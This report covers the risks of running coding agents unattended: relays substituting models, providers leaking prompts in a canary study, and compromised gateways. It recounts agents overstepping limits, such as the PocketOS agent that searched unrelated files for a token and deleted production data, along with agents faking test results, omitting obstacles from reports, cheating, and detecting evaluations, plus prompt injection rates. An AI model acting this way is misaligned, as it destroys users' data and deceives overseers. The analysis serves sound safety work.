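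Zhang and colleagues studied what they call "shadow APIs", services that resell proprietary models in restricted regions through their own keys without documenting where requests go. They chose three popular services from the 17 they had identified and tested eight models on each, 24 combinations in all, between September and December 2025. Their main tool, LLMmap, tries to identify a model by sending it a fixed set of questions and matching its answers to those of known models.

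Eleven of the 24 combinations (45.8%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model only loosely. When the researchers checked the method on test endpoints whose models they knew, LLMmap missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of cases with no substitution. At that rate, 24 endpoints serving the advertised models would produce less than one false alarm on average, so false alarms can't explain all eleven mismatches.

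Only six of the eleven cases look like downgrades, including requests for DeepSeek's reasoning model that seem to have gone to its ordinary chat model. In four others, the match was a newer or larger model than the customer had ordered. For example, two services that advertised Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to deliver Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the remaining case, the match was another version of the same model.

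The most striking downgrade, and the least certain, was on two services where the model offered as GPT-5 had a fingerprint matching GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. Those services scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a set of competition mathematics problems, and a model that small could hardly score that well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can keep up with the original on standard tests, but more likely the fingerprint was wrong or different requests went to different models.

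Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the fingerprint test on all three services, yet its accuracy on medical examination questions was about 37%, compared with 84% on the official service. This was the largest drop in quality in the study, and checking only the model's identity would have missed it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services used the real model but switched off or cut back its reasoning to save money.

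In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten commercial gateways with 55 questions, each asked five times. They trained a program to recognise each model from features of its answers, such as correctness, length and the number of reasoning steps. The program attributed 97% of the official GPT-5 responses to GPT-5. Nine of the gateways offered GPT-5, and for five of them the program attributed at least 89% of the responses to it. For the other four, the shares were 71%, 48%, 35% and 13%.

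A low score doesn't show why the responses differ from the official ones. A gateway that adds its own instructions could lower the score by changing the style of the answers. But a score of 13% is hard to explain this way, and Lin and colleagues found no disclosure of such practices in the gateways' public documents.

Both audits tested models that are now old. The most recent audit, by Wu and colleagues, covers GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They wrote questions that the official model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss, asked each question five times, and flagged a relay if its accuracy differed clearly from that of the official service. They flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. The worst relay answered 41% of the Claude Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official service.

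This suggests that cheap relays are worse, but with only ten in each group, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy and conclude that price is no guide to quality, but 24 data points from three services are too few to support that conclusion. A safer reading of the two studies is that paying more doesn't guarantee getting the real model.

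Wu and colleagues also measured how much substitution their test would miss by running it on official answers mixed with answers from cheaper models. The test always detected the substitution when a much weaker model, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, replaced a quarter of the answers. When GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper relative of Astra, replaced a quarter of Astra's answers, the test detected it only 4% of the time. When Luna replaced half, the test detected it 78% of the time. An operator who sends a quarter of requests to a cheaper, closely related model would therefore probably pass.

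A relay can also change after a customer has tested it. When Wu and colleagues repeated their measurements, seven of the 35 combinations of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. One relay that charged the official price matched Astra closely in the first round. In the second, it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly, so some requests had probably gone to an older model. Some changes were small enough to be noise, and the researchers did not measure how often the official service would gain or lose a flag when compared with itself.

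Some relays also reported far more input than the customer had sent. For a question that the official service counted as 36 tokens, three relays reported about 4,400. Either hidden instructions added to every request or false accounting would explain the difference. Wu and colleagues could confirm that the customer paid for the extra tokens on one of these relays. Lin and colleagues found that eight of their ten gateways charged correctly for the usage they reported, and the other two overcharged by 8% and 63%. Hidden instructions would be more worrying than false accounting for someone running an agent, because the model might follow them as if the harness had sent them.

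### A weaker model in a session nobody watches

None of these audits ran an agent through a full task on a substituted model, so the effects on an unattended session can only be inferred. Small losses of reliability are likely to add up over many steps. If a task takes 20 steps and fails when any step goes wrong, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82% of such tasks, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36%. Agents often notice and repair their mistakes, so the true gap is probably smaller, but a weaker model is also likely to be worse at repairing them.

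A person chatting with a model reads each answer and may notice that the model has become worse, but a developer running an unattended session sees only the result. If a weaker model can't find a rounding error in her invoicing program, it might change the expected total in the test instead. The test would pass, and her customers would receive wrong invoices. The real model could do this too, but she chose it partly because she trusted it not to, and any published test results she relied on describe a model she may not be using.

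Relays may also lose part of a conversation. Lin and colleagues gave models a name and a user preference early in a 25-turn conversation, changed the preference halfway through and asked about both at the end. The official GPT-4o passed the final check in all five runs, compared with two of five through one gateway. The gateway may have dropped part of the conversation to save tokens, or used a different model. If a relay drops the start of an agent's conversation, the agent may lose the user's restrictions, such as an instruction to leave the settings file alone, and carry on without them.

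Substitution can also weaken the automated check that replaces human approval, because Claude Code's reviewer uses the same gateway as the main model by default. An operator who swaps the main model to save money has the same incentive to swap the reviewer, so a cheaper model might both choose the commands and decide whether they are safe to run.

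## Are established providers and gateways safer?

If the developer gives up her relay and pays the normal price for a well-known service, she will know which company receives her requests and what it promises to do with them. In the second half of 2026, a security company tested such promises by putting secrets in requests and waiting to see whether anyone used them.

### Two million prompts, each with its own secrets

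In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported on a test of widely used AI services for Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. From July to November, his team sent the services nearly two million prompts, each containing canary credentials and a unique web address.

*Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) describes several kinds of canary: keys to empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service (AWS), passwords for logging in to remote computers, unique web addresses and references to private code repositories. The researchers put each secret in only one prompt, sent it to one provider, and controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use it. If someone tried a password, the researchers could look up which prompt had contained it.

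Dragos counted any use of a secret as a sign that someone had read the prompt. Someone who logs in with a key has taken it from the prompt and tried to exploit it, but a visit to a web address may mean only that a security program checked the link, as email filters routinely do. The method also identifies the provider that received a prompt more reliably than the company that leaked it, because the provider may have passed the prompt on.

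### Three breaches that the providers had missed

According to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026), attackers broke into three inference providers, companies that run models for other businesses. The earliest breach began in mid-July. None of the three knew until researchers told them.

In the largest breach, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, along with a couple of hundred AWS keys. The stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, which suggests that the attackers were copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems rather than reading a log of finished conversations.

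The thieves tested some of the keys within hours. Then they looked for stored files and more passwords, and tried to add their own users and create keys for Amazon's model service. These accounts were empty, but the cloud key in the invoicing folder would have led them to real invoices. Replacing keys regularly, as China's Ministry of State Security advised relay customers to do, gives little protection against a thief who tries a stolen key the same day.

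The three breaches may not be independent. Secrets from two of the providers were used on the same rented server, which suggests that one attacker compromised both. Dragos also says the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests, which the providers handled alongside the bait. The canaries can't show how many of those requests were copied.

Dragos named none of the three, but several providers have since described incidents of their own. Together AI published a notice on 21 November. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the company had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and kept them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for that repository into public code. An intruder used the credential to download the samples, which came mainly from four days in June and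 July.

The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted, so Together is probably one of Dragos's three. Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, adds that the intruder searched the samples for credentials. The incident also shows that an agent working on a provider's code can harm a customer who has never used that agent.

Intruders also got into the machines that run the models at some other providers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a break-in through a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models. On 8 November, the intruder could have seen requests as the affected server processed them, including those in the company's confidential mode. The intruder also obtained the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older system. Phala reported that an attacker could read requests on one of its servers for about 18 days.

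A security incident at a provider can expose customers who never chose that provider. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that a second security incident at Fireworks AI, another inference provider, exposed some conversations with the assistant in Notion, a note-taking program. Many of those Notion users had probably never heard of Fireworks.

### Sellers who read the requests they carry

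Some of the leaks Dragos found didn't require a break-in. On one marketplace for AI computing, which Dragos doesn't name, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Some sellers offered models at low prices, switched on request logging and collected the data that passed through.

These sellers seem to have been individuals on home internet connections. One of them, in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand on the researchers' servers. The Hacker News account says the same computer also tested several of the planted AWS keys.

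The researchers had sent one of those keys through a different router, but it still reached the seller because that router was forwarding part of its traffic to the marketplace. No customer could have known about this. The router's operator has since told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped. When the team traced about 2,000 routes, it found several hundred systems that it couldn't identify. It also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, much like the extra input that Wu and colleagues found on some relays.

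The marketplace falls between an aggregator and a relay. A customer may deal with a company that has a proper website and a privacy policy, while a stranger's home computer handles the request. According to Cornelißen, Dragos also found that some of the cheap capacity on such marketplaces runs on stolen keys. Keys taken from prompts could therefore supply more of it, which might explain why the attackers in the largest breach tried to create keys for Amazon's model service.

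### MiniMax and the links that opened days later

Web addresses leaked far more often than keys. Between July and October, one Chinese AI lab's systems opened the secret addresses from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models. Privacy settings evidently made little difference, since the systems also opened the addresses from about two thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), the promise not to keep prompts and responses after processing.

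Dragos did not name the lab. Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026) ("MiniMax faces suspicions of data exposure") reports that Reuters identified it as MiniMax on 26 November. OpenRouter had already emailed its customers a warning about MiniMax. 송's *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (2026) ("OpenRouter drops ZDR label over signs that third parties read MiniMax prompts") reports that, according to the email, someone had opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after each request finished.

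Two comparisons suggest that the cause lay in MiniMax's own cloud service. When researchers ran the same test on the same hosting companies with other developers' models, nobody opened the links, with one exception. Nobody opened the links when other companies ran MiniMax's models on their own machines either, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Невідомі отримали доступ до конфіденційних даних користувачів китайського AI-стартапу MiniMax* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report.

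Customers could send requests to MiniMax's cloud without meaning to. Atlas Cloud, Novita and StreamLake, which all sold access to MiniMax models, told OpenRouter that they had forwarded requests to MiniMax. Novita blamed a routing error for some of this in its notice. Atlas Cloud, a US company, had used MiniMax's data centres in Singapore to avoid processing in China. A customer who chose an American host to keep her code away from Chinese companies would still have sent it to one.

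According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), MiniMax explained on 24 November that a security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax says it recorded only web addresses and IP addresses, has deleted the web addresses, and has switched the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed. It found no sign in the requests it checked that outsiders had obtained prompts or responses.

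Much of the evidence fits this explanation. A scanner working through a stored list could well open an address days later, and nobody used the AWS keys in these prompts, which a thief would probably have tried. Atlas Cloud says its own findings agree. An automated scan is also much less serious than an intruder copying everything. But keeping a list of private web addresses is a risk, because an address may be all someone needs to open a confidential document. MiniMax kept addresses even from requests that carried a ZDR setting.

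Two other events are harder to explain. In the first, someone posted a secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the prompt that contained it. Within two minutes, six devices in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link. Dragos had disclosed only its first eight characters, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy. The address logs that MiniMax admits to would also have contained the whole link, so The Hacker News goes too far in treating the post as proof that someone was reading the full prompt. The people in the chat may have been investigating Dragos's complaint.

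In the second event, which began after the link-opening stopped on 22 October, somebody tried to download private code repositories mentioned in prompts, but only in prompts to MiniMax's models. MiniMax did not comment on these attempts or on the Feishu chat, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). Nobody has established who made the attempts.

MiniMax told StreamLake that it had run content moderation on its service until 22 October and switched on zero data retention (ZDR) afterwards. OpenRouter passed this on but could not confirm it. If this is true, companies were selling access to MiniMax models under a ZDR label before MiniMax had switched ZDR on.

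MiniMax has also reportedly linked its storage of prompts to China's rules on content moderation. Chinese law bars AI providers from unlawfully retaining records that identify a user or giving users' input to others. But these restrictions apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they probably don't protect a foreign company whose requests went to Singapore.

### What zero data retention can and can't prevent

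OpenRouter responded on 22 November. According to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), the company removed three providers, withdrew zero data retention (ZDR) eligibility from 125 endpoints (each being one provider's offering of one model) and notified every customer who might have been affected. OpenRouter says the findings showed no breach of its own systems.

The 125 endpoints include some that OpenRouter withdrew as a precaution, so not all of them are proven violations. Cornelißen points out that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos says whether the three removed providers are the three that attackers broke into. OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to test providers continuously and is checking network routes for undisclosed forwarding. Providers must pass a check before they can regain ZDR status.

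On an aggregator, a zero data retention (ZDR) setting controls where a request goes. OpenRouter customers can restrict requests to endpoints with ZDR status. They can also separately exclude providers that may store data, which are allowed by default. Switching off training protects less, because it still allows providers that keep prompts for other purposes. With all of these settings, OpenRouter chooses providers based on what they promise to do with data, but it can't delete anything from a provider's servers or stop the provider from sending the request elsewhere.

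Whether ZDR would have helped depends on how the data got out.

| What happened | How someone obtained the data | Would a fully kept ZDR promise have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest breach in the Dragos study | Intruders copied requests as they arrived | No, since the copying didn't depend on anything the provider stored |
| Together AI | An intruder downloaded stored samples of prompts | Yes, for any request covered by the promise |
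| Marketplace sellers | The seller logged the requests | Yes, but the customer can't hold an unknown seller to it |
| MiniMax | The provider's own monitor stored and opened web addresses | Yes |
| Novita | A routing error sent requests to another company | Only if that company kept the promise too |

In the two smaller breaches that Dragos found, some of the stolen requests had a ZDR setting. This doesn't by itself prove that the providers broke their promise, because the intruders might have copied the requests during processing, when the provider has to hold the text in readable form. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Moore's summary of the problem: "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside".

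ZDR is still worth having because it limits an intruder to the requests that arrive during the break-in, rather than exposing, say, a year of stored logs. Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts. However, OpenRouter's documentation includes an exception for essential safety processes, so some text can be stored even when a provider follows its ZDR policy.

A broken promise does more harm when the user is running a coding agent. Each request includes the context accumulated so far, so a provider or an intruder who keeps a single late request from the invoicing session has nearly the whole session.

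### Why the study gives no rate

Every request that Dragos sent to the breached provider in those October periods was stolen, while a customer who used a provider without intruders lost nothing. The average of about one stolen key per 10,000 prompts (a couple of hundred keys out of two million prompts) sounds reassuring, but it doesn't reflect what happened to either customer.

Counting providers would make more sense than counting prompts, but Dragos chose popular services rather than a random sample of the industry. The count of three is also a minimum, because a canary reveals a thief only if the thief uses it. Liu and colleagues faced the same limit. A careful thief might recognise an empty AWS account as bait, although the thieves in this study evidently didn't.

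Dragos tested whether anyone read the prompts but not whether anyone altered the responses, which is the largest gap for someone running an unattended agent. An intruder who can run programs on an inference server, as the one at NEAR AI could, might also be able to change the tool calls it sends back. Neither NEAR AI nor Dragos reported this happening, but a study of stolen secrets wouldn't have detected it.

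### When the gateway itself is compromised

Intermediaries can also expose data through their own mistakes. In October 2026, the research outlet Cybernews found that 302.ai, an aggregator, had left a storage area open on the internet. *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (Tech Times UK, 2026) reports a total of 17.6 million files, including more than 144,000 logs of AI conversations. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a slightly higher count. Nobody confirmed that a malicious person had found the files before Cybernews did.

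A company can avoid depending on an aggregator's security by running its own gateway, but it then depends on the people who write the gateway software and on everything they use to build it. In March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of the LiteLLM gateway, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python packages. Both versions searched the machine they were installed on for credentials and sent them to the attacker.

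LiteLLM's developers said they believed the compromise had started with Trivy, a security scanner that their automated build system ran. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, which apparently gave them the credentials to publish under LiteLLM's name. They uploaded the two malicious versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process, so the changes never went through its review.

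The statement also said that customers who used LiteLLM's official Docker image were not affected, because the image specified exact versions of its components and did not use the malicious packages. A company was exposed if it automatically installed the newest version during the few hours the malicious packages were available. Specifying an exact version in advance prevented this, even if the company had never looked at the code.

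A relay can read the traffic that customers send it, but the malicious LiteLLM versions ran on the customer's own machines and could take credentials that nobody had put in a prompt. On a gateway server, those credentials are likely to include the keys for every provider the company uses.

Attackers have also taken over gateways that were running genuine software. Microsoft (2026) investigated a case in which attackers could run commands inside a LiteLLM gateway. Such a gateway may hold keys for model providers, its own master keys, records of keys issued to staff, and its database connection details. The redirection flaw that Crosley describes exposed some of the same keys in a different way.

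Microsoft's list also includes the gateway's routing configuration, which decides where each request goes next. An attacker who can change it could send a whole team's requests through their own server and gain the same powers as a dishonest relay. The developers would notice nothing, because their harnesses would still be connected to the company's gateway. This is an inference from the access Microsoft describes, and Microsoft does not report that the attackers did it.

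A gateway therefore concentrates risk as well as control. In the team of twenty developers with four providers, an intruder on one laptop might get four keys and one person's work. An intruder on the gateway gets everyone's keys and can follow all twenty people's sessions.

### Direct access, aggregator, gateway or relay

For privacy, direct access to the company that runs the model exposes the customer to the fewest parties, and Dragos's write-up, as summarised in *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, calls it the smallest exposure available. Some exposure remains, since large US providers also later opened web addresses from the test prompts. One was still doing so more than two months after a single request to its search service.

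Buying access directly also gives less assurance with open-weight models, because many companies can run them. Customers who buy from Together or NEAR AI avoid a router but still depend on a provider that intruders have broken into. Atlas Cloud and Novita could pass even a direct customer's requests to MiniMax.

An aggregator adds a company that can read everything, and by default it may pick a different provider for each request. Customers can reduce the second risk by choosing the providers themselves, as Dragos recommends. But an aggregator can also notify its customers about where their requests went. OpenRouter's emails told each customer how many requests they had sent to MiniMax models, which companies had carried them and over what period, which helps a developer work out which keys to replace. Someone who bought access from an anonymous relay is unlikely to receive such a message.

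A self-hosted gateway removes the outside router, but the provider still reads the requests. It suits a company with staff who can update it quickly and monitor logins. A single developer who would otherwise connect directly to the provider has no outside router to remove, and the gateway adds software that might be compromised.

Relays are the worst choice on the available evidence. A relay has the same access as an aggregator, its sources are often unknown, and Liu and colleagues caught relay operators rewriting tool calls and using stolen keys. But nobody has run the same tampering test on large aggregators or company gateways, so the comparison rests partly on incentives. A large aggregator earns money from honest service and would lose its customers if caught inserting commands. A reseller who can close one shop and open another next week has less to lose. This argument is sound for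 the company's own conduct, but it doesn't apply to an intruder on the company's servers.

The only way to keep requests off other companies' servers is to run the model on the user's own hardware, which limits the choice to open-weight models. The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list costs $6,950, and Dragos thinks that for most teams, running models locally makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

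## What goes wrong when the endpoint is honest?

Suppose the developer drops her relay and connects directly to the company that trained the model. The tool calls that reach her laptop are now the ones the model wrote. But models make mistakes, and in an unattended session the harness executes the mistaken calls too. Running the model on her own hardware wouldn't change this. In 2026, agents deleted databases and most of a working project, with no sign that anyone had tampered with a response. Three of these cases are documented in enough detail to follow step by step.

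### A company database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the company's live production database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the founder, Crane.

The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to the task. A single call to Railway's programming interface then deleted the volume, which held the production data, in nine seconds.

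According to Crane's post, the agent used a Railway token that someone at PocketOS had created to add and remove web domains, and the call that deleted the volume also deleted the backups stored on it. In a later account, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, Smith (2026) writes instead that the agent used an AWS key and then tracked down the backups.

Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab agrees that the agent found a Railway token on the user's machine. Crane says Railway's tokens can't be restricted at all. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it access to everything in the account. Either way, PocketOS had a token on disk that was far more powerful than its staff realised.

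When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. It also quoted a standing rule not to run destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. The rule was only text in the prompt, so nothing enforced it.

Railway's programming interface didn't enforce any safeguards either. Deletions made through it took effect immediately, while volumes deleted through the company's website stayed recoverable for 48 hours. A Railway employee explained this difference in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* to another customer who was trying to recover data.

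Neither Crane nor Abdelwahab says whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. Crane's complaint that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative" suggests that nobody knowingly approved the deletion, but someone could have accepted a prompt without reading it.

PocketOS first restored a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people were arriving to collect their cars. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data, in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Abdelwahab says PocketOS got everything back. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and the deletion had made PocketOS's own backups look unavailable. Deletions through the API now also wait 48 hours.

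### A live database mistaken for a disposable one

In July, a developer reworking the comparison pages of a personal website connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live Supabase database and let the agent study the code, run commands and fix problems with the database's structure and content on its own. Antipov (2026) retells the developer's Reddit post in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("'The database is destroyed. It's my fault'").

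The agent used Prisma, a tool for managing changes to a database's structure. One of Prisma's commands compares two versions of that structure. It can do this using a "shadow" database, a disposable one that Prisma empties and then rebuilds from the project's saved history of changes. The agent gave the live database's address as the address of the shadow database, so Prisma emptied the live database.

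The reset affected all 22 tables, including users, reviews, nearly 130 entries about software tools and 21 comparison setups. The saved history was also out of date and lacked two tables, so Prisma could not recreate even their empty structure.

The developer had granted the agent access to the live database, and Antipov says it could run dangerous commands there without manual confirmation. The developer restored part of the data from backups and other sources. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

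Unlike the PocketOS deletion, this command did not look destructive. It was meant to make a comparison, but one address among its arguments made it dangerous. To spot the danger, a reviewer would have had to recognise the address and know what Prisma does to a shadow database.

In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Prisma's Will Madden (2026) disputes that the agent was the main problem. He calls such disasters "tool failures" and argues that people should be able to delegate database work safely. He has a point, since the tool could have refused to empty a database full of users. But the agent chose the address, and a safer version of Prisma would not have stopped the agent at PocketOS, which never used Prisma.

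### 48,000 files behind 614 links

In the September case, a developer was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("'I broke something'"), he took the sensible precaution of telling Claude Code to copy the files it needed, make and test its corrections on the copies, and leave the original working environment alone. The agent completed ten of eleven repair tasks without trouble. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", the copy used for testing.

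According to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* ("'I broke something': Claude confessed after deleting 48,000 files"; Antipov, 2026), the agent then wrote its own script to delete the old copy of the mirror first, because an existing script couldn't refresh it in place. The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead to other places on the disk. The script followed the junctions and erased the live project they led to.

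The script ran for 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deleted files. Of these, 7,332 belonged to the old mirror, and the developer counts the other 48,218 as live files. The script deleted more than 500 files a second, so he had little chance to intervene once it had started. The agent reported the damage only after the script had finished.

The deletion also reached the folder where Git, a program that records a project's history, stores its data. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted he had no current copy on a remote server. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable, and no published account reports that he recovered the files.

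The accounts also don't include which permission mode he was using. On Windows, Claude Code's built-in sandbox works only if the user installs WSL2, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows. The instruction to leave the originals alone didn't protect them. The agent evidently tried to follow it but was wrong about where the folders led.

### Which sessions ran without approval?

Only the July session is known to have run without manual confirmation, so the other two can't be presented as proof of what happens when people turn approvals off. All three show how much damage a single action can do before a person can react.

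OpenAI provides more direct evidence about settings. In July 2026, it investigated what its employee Thibault Sottiaux called "a handful" of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Sottiaux says this happened most often in Codex's full access mode with both the sandbox and Auto-review off. The model tried to create a temporary folder by changing the setting that tells programs where the user's home folder is, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

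We would expect this if the sandbox and the reviewer were catching such errors. But OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions ran in each mode, so we can't tell from the statement how much safer the other settings are. If most Codex users had full access on, most deletions would happen in that mode even if the other settings were no safer. OpenAI also has an interest in an explanation that involves its customers' settings, though Sottiaux attributes the deletion itself to the model.

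The problem affects more than one company's software. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding harness, reported in *Critical Bug Report* that Gemini 3.1 Pro had wiped a whole Supabase database. According to the agent's explanation, it had been trying to reset an administrator's password. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C: Drive and Deleted Everything* said that shell commands on Windows had no sandbox yet and that the Auto-Run setting executed whatever the model generated.

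### A vendor's count of 188 cases

The largest collection of such incidents comes from Cyera, which sells data security products and so benefits if customers worry about agents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) started with 7,246 publicly reported AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026. Its sources included the AI Incident Database, the OECD's trackers, the security press, safety research and practitioners' online discussions.

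The team used a series of prompts to Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the data, pick out relevant cases and sort them into groups, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 344 cases relevant to businesses, including 188 in which an autonomous system caused direct harm without an outside attacker. The published categories are as follows.

| Type of incident | Cases |
|---|---|
| Deleted data or destroyed code | 65 |
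| Weak access controls, bypassed safeguards or escalated privileges | 59 |
| Disrupted services or physical systems | 30 |
| Hidden errors, such as invented records or faked test results | 23 |
| Exposed data or secrets | 22 |
| Financial harm | 19 |

These add up to 218, which matches neither 188 nor 344. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. The table is therefore better for showing what kinds of harm people report than for calculating percentages.

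The collection is also broader than its title suggests. It includes robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers, and problems that individual users reported on GitHub. One user said Claude Code had deleted large parts of a Windows drive, including user profiles, applications and project files, during about 40 minutes when nobody was watching the session. That report is more relevant to unattended agents than most of the business cases, though it relies on the user's own account.

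Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December. They link the rise to the spread of coding agents. More use would produce more accidents even if each session became safer, and journalists and users may also have become quicker to report them. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many sessions people ran, which the collection doesn't record.

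Deletions may also dominate the list because they are easy to notice. A company knows when its database has been deleted, but it may never learn that an agent put a secret in the wrong place. Halamish and Tokarev think that exposed secrets and poor access controls are the most under-reported problems. That seems right, though one would expect a company that sells tools to find these problems to say so.

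In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 47% of respondents said they had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year. This suggests incidents are much more common than Cyera's 188 cases do, but the figures don't conflict, because the survey counts people who had at least one incident of any severity, while Cyera counts cases that became public. Neither figure measures the chance that an agent will damage something in a given session.

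### What system cards and cheating tests add

Developers can test models under controlled conditions, which avoids some of the problems with collected anecdotes. They publish many of the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks at release.

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex greatly reduced these omissions.

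This kind of omission matters more in an unattended session, because the user learns about the missing file only if the model reports it.

OpenAI's tests also led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) describes the problems as more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. A newer model is therefore not necessarily more obedient, although in this case the developer found the problems before customers did.

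Models also differ widely in how often they cheat on tasks when run as agents. In the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026) from Gray Swan, a security company, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rates for the two Google models differ by a factor of about eight, so a company's name doesn't reliably indicate how often its models cheat.

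Cheating and destruction are different failures. An agent that changes the expected invoice total to make a test pass has cheated without deleting anything, and the agent in the September case seems to have made an honest mistake. But PocketOS's agent resembled a cheating one in that it went around an obstacle to finish the job. Halamish and Tokarev found the same pattern in most of their cases, where agents put completing the task ahead of the organisation's security.

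The rates probably don't carry over directly to everyday work, where most tasks offer less reason to cheat. Low rates also call for some caution, because a model that can detect a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. The system card, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (2026), says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of detecting when it was being evaluated.

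Still, a gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large to ignore when choosing a model to run unattended for hours, though a relay can replace the chosen model with another.

### Prompt injection through an honest endpoint

An honest endpoint delivers the model's response unchanged, even when the model has followed an attacker's instructions. Luo and colleagues measured a 42.6% success rate for prompt injection on test tasks that all contained planted text. Most files a programmer opens contain none, so this rate isn't the chance that an ordinary session will go wrong.

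The risk depends on how often an agent encounters planted instructions and how often it follows them. A model that follows them only 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent encounters. A low rate protects a single user much better than it protects users as a group, because one user may never have that many encounters. An attacker who plants instructions in a popular software package can reach hundreds of users' agents at once and needs only one of them to comply.

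Without human approval, malicious text that fools the model is more likely to cause harm. Suppose text in a package file leads the invoicing agent to open the settings file and send the cloud key to a stranger. If the developer had to approve both actions, and had a one-in-three chance of noticing something odd each time, the attack would get past her about 44% of the time (2/3 × 2/3). Without approvals, it would succeed every time the model followed the text, unless a sandbox or another rule stopped it. The one-in-three figure is only an illustration, but any chance of noticing would lower the attack's success rate.

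In the PocketOS case, the agent searched unrelated files for a credential to finish a legitimate task. A prompt-injected agent could do the same, so the potential harm depends on every key it can find on the machine, including those the task doesn't need.

An unattended session also gives the attacker more time. A developer who is watching her agent may stop it when it starts doing something unrelated to invoices. If she is away, the agent can keep following the planted text, and each response it adds to the context makes the unwanted task look more like part of the work.

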